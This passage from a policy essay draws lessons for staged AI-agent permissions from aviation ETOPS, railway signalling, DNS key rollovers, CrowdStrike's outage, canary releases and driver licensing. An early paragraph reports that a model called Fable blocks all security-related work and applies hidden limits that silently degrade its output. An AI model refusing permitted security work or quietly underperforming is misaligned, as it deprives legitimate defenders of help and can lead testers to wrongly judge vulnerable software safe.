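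Rules on what partners may share can add to the harm. In May, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). If a bank finds a flaw in software that a water company also uses, but can't tell the water company until the software's maintainer responds, the early access protects only the bank.

Some legitimate security work also became harder. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that Fable blocks anything related to security, and they object even more to hidden limits, which make a model perform badly without explanation. Their company, Hacktron, sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in looser rules. But a hidden limit could lead a tester to conclude that vulnerable software is safe, whereas a tester who sees a refusal knows to use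 something else.

Hacktron responded by testing whether it could rely more on open-weight models. It gave eight models the same tools and asked them to rediscover 15 flaws that maintainers had already patched in one web application. The open models did slightly worse than the best closed ones. Open models can also cost less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. If refusals lead defenders to switch to open models, developers of closed models can no longer monitor their work.

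Open-source maintainers also lost time. If 19 in 34 of Anthropic's 3,225 unchecked reports were wrong, as with the curl reports that Stenberg analysed, and each took two hours to reject, maintainers would have spent about 3,600 hours rejecting them, or roughly two years of full-time work. Curl may be unusual, but several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic has since launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. They now have more control over when reports arrive, but they still have to sort through the results. They would probably have fixed more during the head start if Anthropic had sent fewer reports and included a tested patch with each one.

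## How did aviation and railways stage permissions across many operators?

Aviation regulators gradually let airlines fly planes further from airports and closer to one another. The regulators could measure the relevant failures, and each step saved airlines money. European railways agreed on a common train control system, but it spread slowly because companies had to pay for it long before most of them could benefit.

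### Flying further from an airport

A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but its crew then needs to land before the other engine fails too. A US rule required these aircraft to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at one-engine speed in still air, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave permission to go further. Extended operations, or ETOPS, is the system for giving that permission. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Boeing (2011) announced that the FAA had approved several versions of the 777 for up to 330 minutes.

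An airline can use a step only if the FAA has approved both the aircraft and the airline. The manufacturer gets each combination of aircraft and engine approved, normally based on that combination's record with every airline that flies it. The airline then has to show that it can maintain the aircraft, train its crews and plan its routes. The design rules in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* require the flight manual to state that approval of the aircraft does not give an airline permission to fly extended operations. An AI developer's tests and a deployer's readiness could likewise be separate conditions.

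| Furthest point from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours, across all airlines | What an airline normally needed before 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 0.05 | No minimum experience |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | A year flying that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 | Approval for 180 minutes |
| Beyond 180 minutes elsewhere | 0.01 | Not available |

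The shutdown rate is an average over the previous 12 months. An aircraft with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could qualify for 120 minutes only if the manufacturer listed repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Airlines could use the 207-minute step only when the airports they needed for a 180-minute route were unavailable, for example because of bad weather.

### What the shutdown limits achieve

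At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, each engine has a 0.00002 chance of shutting down in any hour. On a seven-hour flight, the chance of losing one of the two engines is about 2 × 7 × 0.00002, or 0.00028. The chance of then losing the other during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or 0.00006. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines is about 1.7 in 100 million. With 1,000 such flights a day, this would happen about once every 160 years.

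Doubling the length of the diversion doubles the risk of losing both engines, but halving the shutdown rate cuts it to a quarter. A four-hour diversion at a shutdown rate of 0.01 is therefore safer than a three-hour diversion at 0.02. This is how the FAA could let aircraft fly further while reducing the risk.

The calculation depends heavily on the engines failing independently. If one shutdown in 10,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, that alone would add a risk of 2.8 in 100 million, more than the original estimate. In 1983, for example, a twin-engine aircraft lost all power because it had been given too little fuel, and in 2001 another lost all power after a fuel leak the crew had not noticed. Both landed safely, which the FAA called extremely lucky. The 2007 rule requires a warning while there is still enough fuel to divert.

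Maintenance can create the same problem if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, so airlines must have special procedures for work on both. Two AI agents that check each other carry a similar risk when both run on the same model.

*ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013), a history in the Journal of Air Law and Commerce, describes a critical report that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed for the FAA in 1987. The report found no clear statement of how the agency assessed risk. It also pointed out that the diversion limits assume still air, so a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more. A 120-minute diversion could then take 144 minutes, longer than some fire-suppression systems were designed to last. According to the history, the FAA at first resisted the pilots' union's request for the report, then released it a year after its completion.

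Later rules took more account of these other limits. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the FAA requires the same engine reliability regardless of length, and the system that would run out first sets the maximum diversion time. European regulators preferred a limit that tightened from 0.014 to 0.01 as diversions lengthened from three hours to ten. Both approaches give manufacturers a number to design for, which most AI developers' gates do not.

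### When does an aircraft or airline lose permission?

The FAA monitors shutdowns worldwide for each aircraft and engine, including on flights that stay near airports. If the rate rises above the limit, the agency asks the manufacturers how they will fix the problem. It can order repairs or withdraw the aircraft's approval.

An individual airline's engine shutdown rate is harder to interpret. The FAA gives the example of an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day, or 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown raises the airline's rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit for the longest routes, and keeps it there for a year. An airline with 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below the limit.

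Even if the small airline's engines were twice as reliable as required, it would have about a 31% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. The FAA therefore does not revoke an airline's approval just because its rate is high. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report its corrective action. The FAA can shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval if it finds that several shutdowns share a cause or that the airline's programme has a systemic fault.

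AI deployers could use a similar arrangement. Each deployer would investigate its own incidents, and the developer would calculate the incident rate across all deployers. The developer could then decide whether to move the model back a stage, and each deployer could decide whether to move its own agent back.

They would first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Airlines disputed even the definition of an engine shutdown. The FAA decided to count cases where a pilot briefly switches an engine off and on, even if it then works normally. It does not count automatic restarts or engines that stay on but cannot produce the required thrust. Manufacturers must still report and assess these losses of thrust when they apply for approval based on service experience. This seems sensible, since an aircraft with an excellent shutdown rate could still have a serious problem with thrust.

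### Could testing replace experience?

When Boeing developed the twin-engine 777, approval to fly long distances from an airport normally required about 250,000 engine-hours in service. Each airline also needed a year's experience before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and another year before it could fly up to 180. Airbus's four-engine A340 was exempt from these rules and could cross the Pacific immediately. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes before it carried any passengers.

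The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to do instead:

- design the engines to prevent shutdowns, since earlier rules only required the aircraft to survive one;
- remove causes of shutdowns and diversions that had affected earlier aircraft;
- run an engine through 3,000 cycles of use and fly a complete aircraft on 1,000 simulated airline flights;
- show that failures in testing were similar in number and type to those expected of aircraft already approved for 180 minutes;
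- correct every problem that could affect safety on these routes, and report new ones after the aircraft entered service.

An FAA board reviewed each failure and its repair. If a serious problem required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or allow only a shorter diversion.

One commenter objected that no test programme could show such a low shutdown rate with enough statistical confidence. The FAA agreed, but argued that most failures came from design or manufacturing faults, which thorough testing could expose. On aircraft it had already assessed, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles.

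The test flights could establish little about the engine shutdown rate. By 1995, the programme had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. Even if no engine had shut down, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the limit for a 180-minute approval. With 250,000 engine-hours and no shutdowns, the upper bound would be 0.012, which is within the limit. The FAA therefore relied more on the tests' ability to find faults, and Boeing's ability to fix them, than on a measured failure rate.

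Pilots and a passenger group doubted that this was enough. Robert Reich of the pilots' union called the plan "a pure marketing ploy", though he later wrote that it would make certification more thorough and the aircraft better. Airbus also objected, but it had A340 sales to protect. In The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), Boeing's side argued that mainland US to Hawaii was the only busy route that required 180 minutes. That would mean fewer passengers faced the longest diversions, but it also suggested that waiting would cost airlines less than the campaign implied.

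European authorities were more cautious. They would allow diversions of up to 120 minutes at first, then 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for two of the engine types and 50,000 for the third, a new General Electric design. Even 50,000 hours without a shutdown would leave an upper bound of 0.06 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, three times the limit. This condition could not show that the engines met the limit either, but it gave hidden faults more time to appear while diversions were still limited to 120 minutes.

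In May 1995, a week before the first version of the 777 entered service, the FAA approved it for extended flights away from diversion airports. This was the first such approval for an aircraft that had not yet carried passengers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing 777 Clears Key Hurdle*. To reassure its pilots, United Airlines stayed within 120 minutes' flying time of a diversion airport for the first few months. Norris reported for FlightGlobal that British Airways had dropped its plan to use the aircraft on extended routes from the start.

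About eight years later, a United 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew for 177 minutes on the other before landing in Hawaii. One safe diversion is little evidence of the failure rate, but the tests before approval had covered this kind of event, with eight three-hour diversions on one engine.

This is encouraging for AI developers, whose new models also have no service record. But the FAA knew from earlier aircraft how soon faults usually appeared. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents, and engines don't face attackers looking for new ways to make them fail. The European approach is probably the better example for now, with demanding tests before release and a period of limited permissions afterwards.

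The tests also required a lot of work from the regulator. *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* cites a figure of 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as any other aircraft had needed. That is about 67 people working for a year at 1,800 hours each. An authority that had to judge several AI models every few months would need many more staff or a much narrower set of tests.

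### Did the steps make flying safer?

Twin-engine ETOPS flights rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell from about 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, which the FAA had considered the best achievable, to 0.01 or lower. The agency credits its design and maintenance requirements for much of the improvement.

Engines might have improved without these requirements, so the trend does not show how much the requirements contributed. There is better evidence for the maintenance practices, because airlines also tried them on aircraft that did not need approval. *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* reports that United introduced them on its four-engine 747s and found far fewer engine shutdowns. This was the airline's own account, and other changes may have helped, but United had little reason to adopt expensive procedures that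 did not work.

Airlines had a strong financial incentive to prevent shutdowns. At an industry seminar in 1991, they estimated that a shutdown cost $850,000 on average, more than the average annual profit from an aircraft, which a separate study put at about $639,000. Better maintenance could therefore pay for itself even without the fuel savings from more direct routes.

The requirements also drew attention to risks in older types of aircraft. An aircraft with four engines might have to divert because of a fire or a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing studied a 16-hour route and found that a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves could not reach either end of the route at low altitude if it lost cabin pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight. In 2007, the FAA extended some ETOPS rules to passenger aircraft with three or four engines. Regulators could likewise miss a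 known danger in older AI systems if they exempted those systems completely from a staged programme for new ones.

### Flying closer together

Airlines also needed permission to use reduced vertical separation, which cut the height gap between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000. It applies between 29,000 and 41,000 feet and adds six usable flight levels. Ordinary altimeters had not been accurate enough for the smaller gap at these heights.

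Regulators first allowed smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over part of the North Atlantic in March 1997. The change reached parts of the Pacific in 2000, most of Europe in January 2002 and US domestic airspace in January 2005. Each region could learn from earlier ones, but it had to change its own procedures on an agreed date. Neighbouring control centres could safely use different gaps only if they arranged how aircraft would move between them.

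The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, set common requirements. An aircraft needs two independent systems for measuring altitude, an autopilot that can hold its altitude, an alarm that sounds when the aircraft strays from that altitude, and a transponder that reports its altitude. For a group of similar aircraft, the average altimeter error must be no more than 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations must be no more than 245 feet.

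National authorities approve the aircraft and the airline, and regional monitoring agencies keep lists of the approvals, so an airline can use its home country's approval in another country's airspace. An airline without approval generally has to fly lower, where a jet burns more fuel. Some regions exempt certain aircraft, such as military ones, and controllers keep these 2,000 feet from other traffic.

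The monitoring agencies check aircraft heights as well as relying on the approvals. Ground stations measure an aircraft's actual height from its transponder signals and compare it with the height it should have at its assigned pressure level. Portable satellite receivers can do the same on board. These checks matter because a faulty altimeter gives the wrong height to the pilot, the autopilot and the transponder alike, so the controller's screen could show two aircraft 1,000 feet apart when the real gap was much smaller.

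ICAO's safety target is no more than five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from a loss of vertical separation, and technical errors in holding height may account for no more than half of that. A region with 10 million flight hours a year could expect one such accident every 20 years and still meet the target. Regulators cannot wait that long to see whether a stage is safe, so they measure how far aircraft stray and how close routes pass, then use a model to estimate the risk of a collision.

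Monitoring has found that some altimeters become less accurate over time, so a single check is not enough. ICAO now expects airlines to have at least two aircraft of each type group checked every two years, or every 1,000 flight hours if that takes longer. Agencies also find aircraft using the airspace without approval.

Human error has often been a larger problem than equipment error. A pilot may climb to the wrong level, or one control centre may fail to tell the next about a change. In several regions, such errors have pushed the estimated total risk above the target even though the technical risk stayed within it. Stricter altimeter testing would not prevent these errors. An equivalent monitoring programme for AI agents would have to check handovers between organisations as well as the model's own mistakes.

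### Controlling trains across borders

The European Train Control System (ETCS) was meant to replace more than 20 national systems that warn drivers and stop trains. A train that crosses several borders may need equipment for each country's system. With ETCS, a computer on the train calculates a safe speed from information about the track ahead and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast.

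The original specifications define three main levels:

| Level | How the train gets permission to continue | How the railway knows where the train is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Devices between the rails send it information as it passes, usually alongside ordinary signals | Equipment on the track |
| 2 | A control centre sends it information continuously by radio | Equipment on the track |
| 3 | A control centre sends it information continuously by radio | The train reports its position and confirms that no carriages have come loose |

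Level 3 can let trains run closer together with less equipment on the track. In 2023, the EU merged Level 3's functions into Level 2. The levels describe how the equipment works, and a railway can install Level 2 without having used Level 1.

A common specification did not make the equipment fully compatible. Countries kept different operating rules and chose different options within the standard, and suppliers interpreted some requirements differently. A train that worked on one country's ETCS lines could therefore need changes and further tests before it ran on another's. For many years it also needed separate approval from each national authority. Since 2019, the EU Agency for Railways has been able to authorise trains for use in several countries, but it must still take national rules into account.

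New software versions made this harder. A train with the third main version, or "baseline", can generally use lines built for the second, but a train with the second cannot use a line that requires features from the third. A railway that upgrades its tracks too early can exclude trains that are only a few years old, while one that waits cannot use the new features. AI companies face the same choice when they change a permission format that other companies' agents depend on.

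In 2017, the European Court of Auditors found that the system covered only about 4,100 kilometres of the main European corridors at the end of 2016, or 8% of the distance due by 2030. To meet that deadline, railways would have had to equip about 3,350 kilometres a year, nearly as much as they had equipped in total by the end of 2016. Coverage later grew, but it was still well under half in the mid-2020s.

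The auditors estimated that the full programme could cost up to €190 billion by 2050. They found that the EU had started it without an overall cost estimate or adequate planning. Many companies that owned tracks or ran trains were reluctant to invest because they had no business case of their own, and EU grants could cover only a small part of the cost.

Partial ETCS coverage is of little use to some train companies. If 900 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre route have ETCS, a locomotive still needs the old equipment for the remaining 100, so its owner pays for both systems until the last section is ready. The track owner likewise cannot remove the old signals while many trains still depend on them. Small countries can avoid these problems more easily. Luxembourg has equipped its whole network, although trains that continue abroad may still need other systems.

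### Why did aviation move faster?

An airline that qualified for 120-minute ETOPS could fly a shorter route the next day, even if none of its competitors had applied. Reduced vertical separation required many airlines to prepare together, but regions set a firm date and kept most unapproved aircraft out of the best altitudes. In contrast, a train company that bought ETCS early often got no benefit until the track owner had bought it too.

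Common permissions for AI agents are likely to face the same problem as the railways. A hospital gains little from having its agent send signed delegations that no insurer can read, and insurers have little reason to install software to read them before any hospital sends them. Adoption could start with one pair of organisations and one frequent task, such as checking a patient's cover, where both save money straight away. If that isn't enough, a large customer or a government could pay the first organisations to join, or set a date after which it will accept only agents that use the common format.

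Authority mattered as well as money. An airline knew which authority could refuse it permission, and other countries usually accepted that authority's approval. Aviation still had no single regulator for every decision, and the FAA and its European counterparts disagreed about the 777. AI deployers have no equivalent authority. A developer can withdraw a model and a bank can reject a payment, but neither can approve an agent for use everywhere.

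A new AI authority would find it harder to set numerical limits. The same type of engine can fly for years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months and a deployer may change its tools the next day. For modified aircraft, the FAA considers how much the new design shares with the old one and how much past experience should count. Developers could do the same for small updates, provided they tested the changed parts.

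## How were changes to the internet and widely used software staged?

Internet engineers have made three major changes to the top of the domain name system since 2010. They made each change in stages, although nobody could order the system's thousands of operators to prepare. Large software companies often stage their updates too. CrowdStrike, a security company, staged new versions of its main program but not the small data files it sent out between versions. In July 2024, one of those files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

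The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Internet providers, companies and universities run resolvers, which look up names for their users. A resolver with no stored information about example.com first queries a root server, which directs it to the servers for .com. If resolvers could not use the root's answers, their users would lose access to most websites as stored answers expired. There are 13 root servers, lettered A to M, and most are groups of machines. Twelve organisations ran them in 2010. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the root.

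### Signing the root with a fake key

DNS originally gave resolvers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The DNSSEC extension adds digital signatures, which a resolver can check using the root's public key. *DNSSEC Deployment for the Root Zone* (Abley, Knight and Larson, 2010) describes how ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data, planned to introduce the signatures.

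Signed answers are larger, and some firewalls might block them. About 70% of the queries reaching one root server already asked for signatures, although few resolvers checked them. The change would therefore affect many operators who had never decided to use DNSSEC. The planners also worried that a rollback could disrupt service for early adopters who had come to rely on the signatures.

The planners therefore used realistic signatures but published a fake public key. It contained readable text explaining that it was invalid, with an address to contact. Resolvers received answers of realistic size, but nobody could check the signatures or come to depend on them. ICANN's *Root Zone DNSSEC Deployment Technical Status Update 2010-07-16* (2010) gives the dates:

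| Date in 2010 | Root servers that switched | Servers with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | L | 1 |
| 10 February | A | 2 |
| 3 March | I, M | 4 |
| 24 March | D, E, K | 7 |
| 14 April | B, C, F, G, H | 12 |
| 5 May | J | 13 |
| 15 July | All 13 replaced the fake key with the real one | 13 |

Until 5 May, a resolver that could not receive large answers could still use a server that had not switched. At each stage, the planners looked for traffic moving to those servers, which would suggest how many resolvers were likely to have trouble once every server had switched.

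ICANN and VeriSign recommended each step, and a US government agency authorised it. The plan set "broad parameters" for the analysis but no numerical pass mark. The data also had gaps, because some operators did not record traffic in every session. ICANN and VeriSign's *Final Report on DNSSEC Deployment Testing and Evaluation in the Root Zone* (2010) still judged the data sufficient and found no harmful effects. The two organisations had tested the rollback from the fake key only in a laboratory, to avoid an unnecessary change to the live system. According to Abley's *Root Zone DNSSEC Deployment Technical Status Update* (2010), they moved the last step from 1 to 15 July to allow more analysis. A day after that step, ICANN knew of no reported harm.

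The fake key could show whether answers arrived, but not whether resolvers would check them correctly. Operators could turn on checking later, when they were ready.

Organisations introducing common permissions for AI agents could copy this method. A hospital's agent could attach dummy delegation tokens to its requests while staff at the insurer approved the requests as before. If the tokens caused errors, the hospital could stop sending them without affecting any patient's claim.

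### Replacing the root's main key

Every resolver that checks signatures needs a copy of the root's main public key. The key dated from 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it for the first time on 11 October 2017. A resolver with only the old key would then reject genuine answers. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a study of the change, reports that this could have left up to 13% of internet users unable to look up names.

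All the root servers would switch to the new key together, so ICANN staged the preparation instead. It published the new key alongside the old one on 11 July 2017. Most resolver software could add the new key automatically after seeing it continuously for 30 days. The wait makes it harder for someone who has stolen the old key to add a key of their own.

A new protocol also let resolvers report which keys they trusted. One of its designers recalled in CircleID (2017) having thought it would come too late for the 2017 change. But by September, about 1,400 addresses a day were sending reports, according to *Root KSK roll delayed* (2017), a message to DNS operators. Müller and colleagues found that about 8% of reporting addresses still lacked the new key after the 30 days, and that this share had stopped falling.

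On 27 September, two weeks before the planned date, ICANN postponed the change. ICANN (2017) explained that a significant number of resolvers used by internet providers and network operators were not ready.

Eight per cent of 1,400 is only about 110 addresses, and only recent versions of some resolver programs sent reports. Postponing still seems right, because the old key continued to work and waiting did little harm, while going ahead might have cut off millions of people.

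### What did the reports mean?

The figures were worse in data from February and March 2018, when about 509,000 of 1.2 million reporting addresses, or 42%, signalled the old key. Many sent a single report and almost no other queries, which is odd for a resolver that serves many people.

Müller and colleagues compared these reports with all the traffic reaching one root server. Many of the odd addresses had also looked up the website of the same VPN provider, which routes customers' internet traffic through its own servers. The provider's app contained a resolver and a file with only the old key, so one app had made it look as though a huge number of operators were unprepared. The researchers contacted the provider in April, and such reports became much less common after it updated its desktop software.

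The reports had other problems. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used. Some addresses reported the new key at one moment and only the old one at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. The reports also did not show how many people used each resolver, so one person's laptop could count as much as an internet provider with a million customers.

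By mid-2018, the share of resolvers with only the old key was back at around 8%, the level that had led ICANN to postpone. This time ICANN went ahead, which was reasonable because researchers now expected the change to affect few users. But this means that the share of resolvers with only the old key was a poor gate condition, and the share of users with no prepared resolver to fall back on would have been a better one.

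Deployers of AI agents could make the same mistake when they count how many agents have installed an urgent fix. If 8% haven't, those might all be test accounts, or they might include the agent that pays every supplier.

### Who lost service?

ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018. Resolvers could keep their stored copy of the root's keys for up to 48 hours, so they did not all switch at once. About 7% of the study's measuring points had the new signatures within an hour, more than half had them after 16 hours, and 99.5% had them after 48. One large European internet provider refreshed its stored copy just before the change to see how other operators fared first.

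Müller and colleagues used about 10,000 measuring devices around the world. Every hour, each device sent its resolvers two requests, one for a name with a valid signature and one for a name with an invalid signature. A working resolver that checks signatures should answer the first request and reject the second.

| Result among 35,719 resolver addresses | Number |
|---|---|
| Began rejecting valid answers at some point after the change | 970 (2.7%) |
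| Stopped checking signatures at some point after the change | 747 (2.1%) |
| From these two groups, asked the root for its keys over 1.5 times as often as before | 359 |
| Of the 359, back to normal within an hour | 218 |
| Of the 359, back to normal later, after a median of over 39 hours | 138 |
| Of the 359, still not normal when measurements ended | 3 |

Some of the 1,717 resolvers in the first two rows may have failed for unrelated reasons. The new key is more likely to have caused the failures of the 359 that also queried the root for its keys much more often.

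About 1% of measuring points (175 devices) had no working resolver at some point. Over 70% of these had trouble for an hour or less. The worst known case was a well-publicised outage at Eir, an Irish internet provider. Eir's requests for the root's keys peaked a day after the change and took three days to return to normal, which is strong evidence that the new key caused the outage.

ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* called the rollover an "overwhelming success", and Müller and colleagues broadly agree. The postponement's contribution is harder to judge. It gave operators an extra year to install the new key, but if most of the unprepared resolvers served few people, the rollover might have gone fairly well in 2017 too.

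APNIC Labs, a research group at the Asia-Pacific internet registry, measured readiness by checking whether users' resolvers trusted the new key. It measured harm separately, by counting users whose resolvers checked signatures. Measuring readiness can help an organisation decide whether to proceed, but the organisation also needs a direct measure of harm to know when to roll back.

### A fault that appeared three months later

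In January 2019, ICANN marked the old key as revoked, which told resolvers to delete it. Everyone involved expected this to be a "non-event", according to Verisign (2019). Before the key change, Verisign's two root servers received about 15 million requests a day for the root's keys. The number rose to 75 million after the change, passed 200 million within a day of the revocation and reached 1.15 billion by 21 March, when these requests made up almost 7% of the servers' traffic. It fell sharply on 22 March, when ICANN removed the old key from the root.

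Müller and colleagues traced some of the requests to BIND, a popular resolver program. One source was a university laboratory exercise that somebody had left running. The researchers started BIND 20 times with the same settings, and it sometimes sent a few requests and sometimes a flood of them. A single test before the revocation could therefore easily have missed the fault.

The old key also reappeared, and by the end of July 2019 almost 39% of reporting addresses listed it. One cause was a version of the Ubuntu operating system that still included both keys. Computers set up after the revocation notice was removed from the root could not detect from the root that the old key was no longer valid. This did little harm because the key had not been stolen and ICANN destroyed every copy. But a deployer that reinstalled an AI agent from an old backup could restore a dangerous permission in the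 same way. Müller and colleagues recommend continuing to publish a revocation until systems have almost certainly removed the old key.

ICANN published the next key in January 2025, 21 months before the change on 11 October 2026. The original 2017 plan had allowed three months. ICANN (2026) asked operators to check their systems, particularly those with older software or keys that staff had entered by hand. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relayed ICANN's announcement that the change had gone as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, the step that caused the flood of requests last time.

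### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of an attack. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor software, so others would encounter new faults first. That choice did not apply to the small files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once so it could respond quickly to new attacks.

CrowdStrike's root-cause report, published in August 2024, explains how one of these files caused the outage:

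1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of detection rule with 21 inputs. The sensor supplied only 20.
2. In March and April, CrowdStrike released four sets of these rules. None needed the 21st input, so they worked.
3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it released a rule that did need the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking software also expected 21 inputs and let the rule through. Sensors tried to read an input that did not exist, which crashed Windows.
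4. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it.

Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that already had it crashed every time they started, and staff often had to repair them one by one. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

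Staging the sensor software did not reveal the fault, because nothing had used the 21st input yet. Staging the rule file probably would have revealed it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 computers might have crashed. But a crashed computer can't report an error, so the company would also have had to treat missing reports as a warning.

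The best argument for sending the rules to everyone at once is that attackers may already be using a new technique. But this fault appeared almost immediately, so even a 15-minute stage could have prevented most of the damage.

CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading a missing input. It also sends new rules to successively larger groups of machines, waits between groups and rolls back if it finds a problem. Customers can choose when to receive the rules. This helps an individual hospital, but if every hospital chooses to go last, the early groups won't reveal faults that affect only hospital equipment. Some hospitals could volunteer a few non-critical computers for an early group.

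An AI deployer could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by introducing a new model over several weeks but changing the agent's instructions, tools or permissions for everyone in one afternoon. Any of these changes could trigger a fault that the earlier stages could not have revealed.

### How canary releases work

Software companies call a small first release a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. A typical canary release has four steps:

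1. The operator sends perhaps 2% of traffic to servers with the new version.
2. It sends similar traffic to a control group with the old version at the same time.
3. Software compares errors, delays and crashes between the two groups.
4. If the new version is clearly worse, the software automatically returns everyone to the old one. Otherwise, the operator sends it more traffic.

The control group makes small problems easier to see. Suppose requests normally fail 0.1% of the time, but 5% fail with the new version. With 2% of traffic on the new version, the overall failure rate rises only to about 0.2%, which might look like normal variation. Comparing the new version's 5% with the control group's 0.1% makes the problem obvious. *Automated Canary Analysis at Netflix with Kayenta* (2018) describes starting new servers for the control group as well, because long-running servers can perform differently.

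### What do canaries catch and miss?

*Gandalf* (Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors staged updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Over 18 months, the system caught every harmful update to one part of the cloud and 99.8% of those to another. Between 5% and 8% of its warnings were false alarms. These are Microsoft's own results, and they may leave out harm that nobody traced to an update.

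Davidovič and Beyer (2018) estimate in *Canary Analysis Service* that automated comparisons at Google probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Teams that did not use the service had noticeably more incidents. This may be partly because more careful teams were more likely to adopt it.

Canaries still miss faults that are inactive during the test. In May 2025, Google released new code for its cloud service one region at a time, but nothing used the faulty part during the rollout. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields activated it. Google's systems copied the change around the world within seconds, which caused a global outage. Like CrowdStrike, Google had staged the code but not the data that triggered the fault.

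Other faults appear only when many people use the new version. Suppose a database can handle 10,000 requests a second and normally receives 8,000. A new version of an app makes twice as many requests. If 1% of users have it, the total rises to 8,080, which the database can handle. If 25% have it, the total reaches the limit of 10,000. The database then slows down for people using the old version too, so comparing the two groups may not show which version is responsible. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes testing changes on a few servers and then on a cluster of thousands, partly to find problems of this kind.

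Agents from different companies could overload a supplier's system in the same way. If 50 customers each give a new agent to 2% of their staff, every customer sees a small, successful test. If they all expand to the rest of their staff the next week, the supplier may receive 50 times as many requests from the new agents. The supplier could prevent this by limiting how many requests it accepts from each customer and asking customers to tell it before they expand.

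## What do graduated licences for drivers and driverless cars show?

Graduated licences have reduced crashes among the youngest drivers. In the United States, much of the reduction seems to come from teenagers getting their licences later, and fatal crashes among 18-year-olds rose. Researchers can measure these effects by comparing states and countries that adopted the licences at different times. California also stages its permits for driverless cars, but there is no similar comparison to show what those permits achieved.

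### How graduated licensing works

A learner first drives only with a fully licensed adult. In the intermediate stage, the learner can drive alone but not in the riskiest conditions, usually late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, describes current best practice as 70 hours of supervised driving, a minimum age of 17 for driving alone, and an intermediate stage that bans teenage passengers and restricts driving after 8 p.m.

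*Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers* (Moore and Morris, 2022) describes how New South Wales, Australia, licenses new drivers in stages, using time, practice and tests. From age 17, learners can get a first-year provisional licence if they have held a permit for long enough, completed the required hours of practice and passed two tests. After at least a year, they can move to a second provisional licence, and after two years on that, to an unrestricted one. Until then, they must display signs that show their stage, so a police officer can tell which limits apply. A delegation token could similarly show which limits apply to an AI agent.

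### Fewer crashes at 16

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011), a systematic review published by the health research organisation Cochrane, covers 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. All the studies compared crash rates across whole populations, so they could show what happened after a law changed, but usually not how strictly police enforced it or whether a particular driver obeyed it.

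The programmes and methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate. After adjustment for trends among other drivers, the per-capita rate of crashes involving 16-year-olds fell by a median of 11% in the first year and 15.5% in later years, when the reductions ranged from 8% to 27%.

The adjustment can make a large difference. In one programme, the crash rate for 16-year-olds fell by 34%, from 387 to 256 per 10,000 people. But the rate for people aged 25 and over fell by 13% in the same period, so the reviewers attributed a fall of only 21% to the programme.

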